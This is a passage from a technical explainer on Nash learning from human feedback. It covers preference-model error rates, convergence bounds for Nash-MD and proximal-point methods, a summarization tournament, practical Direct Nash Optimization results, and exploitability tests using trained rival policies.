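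Their experiments give an idea of the size of the problem. They trained five small preference models on separate sets of about 10,000 comparisons, labeled by a larger language model instead of people. On 37,614 new comparisons, the average of the five predictions picked the wrong answer 24.3% of the time. On the tenth of comparisons where the models disagreed most, it was wrong 40.6% of the time. Errors were therefore more common where the models disagreed. But these error rates aren't estimates of δ, because even a perfect model of a divided population will often disagree with a single verdict.

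A second test gives more information about δ. Formenti and colleagues trained the two policies of the Leader–Follower game described earlier, then collected up to 11 verdicts from the labeling model on each of 1,600 new comparisons. Of these comparisons, 7.0% met three conditions: the disagreement was high enough to flag the comparison, the labeling model favored one answer by more than 80% to 20%, and the preference models on average favored the other. With untrained policies, the rate was 2.6%. In each of these cases, the preference models' average has an estimated error of more than 0.3 on that pair. If δ has to cover such pairs, the floor is below 0.2 even with perfect training and no penalty.

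Most rivals won't give only the answers that the preference model gets most wrong, so their win rates need not come near that floor. But looking for disagreement between models can't rule out a rival that does. Even after training, the disagreement flag caught only 49.2% of the reversed preferences, since several models can share the same mistake. The search made errors easier to find without making them more common, as the trained policies produced fewer reversals overall than the untrained ones (19.4% against 34.3%).

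Munos and colleagues penalize distance from the reference policy partly because a preference model is often more accurate on answers like those of the reference policy. This gives engineers a reason to keep the penalty. Reducing its weight, τ, raises the formally guaranteed minimum win rate against policies far from the reference, but the preference probabilities used to calculate that minimum are then less trustworthy.

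### Whether the last policy is the winner

Many algorithms approach the equilibrium only in the average of their policies over all rounds. In fictitious play, each round's policy is the best response to an even mixture of all earlier policies. In the 40/35/25 population, this could mean always answering A for some rounds, then always C, then always B. Each of these policies loses to some rival, but over many rounds the shares of A, B and C approach the winner's 50%, 20% and 30%.

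When an algorithm converges only on average, the guarantee applies to the mixture of the policies from all rounds, as in the theoretical version of Swamy and colleagues' algorithm. Last-iterate convergence is more useful because the final policy itself approaches the equilibrium.

Nash-MD, from Munos and colleagues, has this property. Each step first pulls the current policy slightly toward the reference policy to form an opponent. It then starts from that opponent and raises the probability of answers that beat it. For policies that store a separate probability for every answer, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy after T steps is at most

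8 / (τ²·(T + 1))

Munos and colleagues used τ = 0.008 and 10,000 steps in their language-model experiments, which makes the bound 12.5 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of K nats changes any win rate by at most √(K/2). At 12.5 nats that limit is 2.5, which is no constraint because win rates lie between 0 and 1. The bound would guarantee that every win rate is within one percentage point of the equilibrium's only after about 625 million steps.

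Actual training may converge much faster than this worst case. A stronger penalty also tightens the bound. At τ = 0.1, 10,000 steps bring every win rate within 20 points, but the equilibrium then guarantees no minimum win rate against a rival only 5 nats further away than itself. The theorem also doesn't cover language models, whose parameters affect many answers at once. The version of Nash-MD for neural networks takes single gradient steps and builds its opponent one token at a time, so the opponent differs slightly from the one in the theorem.

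In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) extend the theory to policies with shared parameters. They first study plain self-play, in which the policy trains against its current self, and prove that its last policy converges with high probability, but only if the KL penalty is strong enough. Convergence is difficult because the best reply to the policy changes with every update.

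Their solution adds a second penalty for moving away from the previous round's policy. This makes each round's game stable enough for self-play to solve. The resulting policy then becomes the reference for the second penalty in the next round. Over the rounds, the policies approach the equilibrium of the original penalized game, and the original penalty no longer needs a minimum strength.

One assumption of the proof is that the gradient stays large whenever a rival can still exploit the policy, apart from an error term that more training doesn't remove. Nobody has established this for large neural networks. The number of comparisons in the bound also grows quickly, roughly as 1/ε⁴ in the general case with many prompts, so halving the remaining error takes about 16 times as many comparisons.

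Tiapkin and colleagues found that a practical version, Nash Prox, ended up less exploitable than the alternatives in artificial games where they could compute the best rival. Several other methods at times became more exploitable as training continued. In their language-model test, which used a 4-billion-parameter model and a larger model as judge, Nash Prox beat Online IPO, a form of plain self-play, in 56.3% of comparisons and Online DPO, which doesn't aim for the equilibrium, in 53.4%. But Online DPO beat Online IPO in 52.8% of comparisons, so aiming for the equilibrium didn't reliably produce the better model.

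### The summarization tournament

A win rate against one rival can prove that a policy lacks the full guarantee, but not that it has it. A tournament among many policies is a somewhat better test. Munos and colleagues ran one in 2024 with models that summarize Reddit posts. All the policies started from the same model. The NLHF policies trained for 10,000 steps using a preference model and differed mainly in the opponent they trained against. A much larger language model, PaLM 2 Large, then compared the summaries from all the policies, with 2,000 samples for each pair.

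| Opponent during training | Win rate over the starting model | Win rate over the RLHF policy | Win rate over the mixture-trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model only | 94.3% | 14.8% | 16.3% |
| Current policy (self-play) | 98.3% | 48.9% | 40.8% |
| Mixture, one eighth starting model | 98.2% | 59.8% | – |

The policy trained only against the starting model beat that model but lost badly to nearly everything else, as one would expect from optimizing against a fixed opponent. More surprisingly, it was also worse at beating the starting model than policies trained against other opponents were.

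Munos and colleagues suggest that this policy may have overfitted to the preference model. That can't be the whole explanation, because the policy also scored worse under the preference model itself. It was trained to maximize its penalized payoff against the starting model, yet it reached only 0.933, while the mixture-trained policy reached 0.986. An exact best response would have had the highest payoff, so training evidently stopped well short of one, perhaps because an opponent that nearly always loses provides little information about what to improve. The result is therefore good evidence that the choice of opponent affects how well training works, but weaker evidence about the value of an equilibrium.

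The mixture-trained policy beat all 13 others, with a win rate of 53.0% in its closest match. That is consistent with the guarantee, but Munos and colleagues trained none of the 13 specifically to beat it. They also warn against treating the results as a comparison of NLHF and RLHF, since the two used different learned models as well as different objectives.

### A practical method without the theory's guarantee

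The practical version of Direct Nash Optimization, which Rosset and colleagues proposed in 2024, differs greatly from the theoretical one. In the theoretical version, each round scores answers by their win rate against the current policy and shifts probability toward those that score higher. An equal mixture of the policies from all rounds then converges to the von Neumann winner.

In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the practical version and ran it in 2024. For each prompt, the model being trained wrote five answers, and GPT-4o wrote a sixth and scored all six from 0 to 6. Pairs of answers whose scores differed enough became training data for DPO. After three rounds, the researchers kept the last model.

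For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 31.7% to 45.3%. For Mistral 7B Instruct, a weaker model, it rose from 6.8% to 18.4%. Each result comes from a single training run. GPT-4o was the teacher, the opponent and the judge, so some of the gain may come from the models learning to write like GPT-4o. When a larger Llama model scored the answers during training instead, the 8B model reached 40.1%, or 62% of the original gain, but GPT-4o was still the judge.

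Tsai and colleagues say that the practical procedure "does not inherit these guarantees". They did not evaluate the mixture that the theorem covers or test intransitive preferences. Scoring the six answers on a single scale would hide any cycle among them.

The teacher's answers also contributed much of the improvement. In a separate set of runs, the full method reached 43.9%, and removing GPT-4o's answers lowered this to 37.0%, erasing more than half of the gain over the original model. The study is good evidence that repeated rounds of AI-scored comparisons can improve a small model by this judge's standards, but it provides almost no evidence about how close the result is to a von Neumann winner. A final win rate below one half is consistent with the guarantee, because the guarantee covers only rivals from the same class of policies, and an 8B model may be unable to write what GPT-4o writes.

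### Training a rival to win

The direct way to test the guarantee is to freeze the trained policy and train a rival to beat it. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes this procedure for an AI player of Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. Because the policy is fixed, training the rival is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. The policy is at least as exploitable as the rival's results show, since a better-trained rival might find more weaknesses.

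*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) measured exploitability in language models directly, using a version of matching pennies, where one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. For each of six models, an opponent used half of the model's replies to choose its best action and played against the other half. The opponent gained between 15.9% and 56.2% over its equilibrium payoff. When the models had access to a randomizer, the gains ranged from −1.5% to 13.7%. Models that have to produce randomness themselves can evidently be quite predictable. These models were following prompts and had not been trained toward the equilibrium of a preference game, so the percentages don't apply to NLHF policies.

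Two experiments come closer to the preference game. In Pásztor and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, a Follower that had never seen the Nash-MD-PG policy's answers beat them 59.4% of the time. Formenti and colleagues compared an NLHF policy with their Leader, which had trained only to avoid disagreement among preference models. The labeling model preferred the Leader's answers 54.89% of the time. Neither rival had trained specifically to beat the policy it faced, and a rival that had might have won by more.

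Those losses may have occurred because the NLHF policy stopped short of its equilibrium, the preference model was wrong, or the rival was further from the reference policy than the NLHF policy was. Training a rival with the same preference model and KL penalty could help separate these causes. The amount by which its payoff exceeded one half, according to that model, would be a lower bound on the error due to unfinished training. Having people judge the same pairs of answers would then show how much the preference model's errors add.
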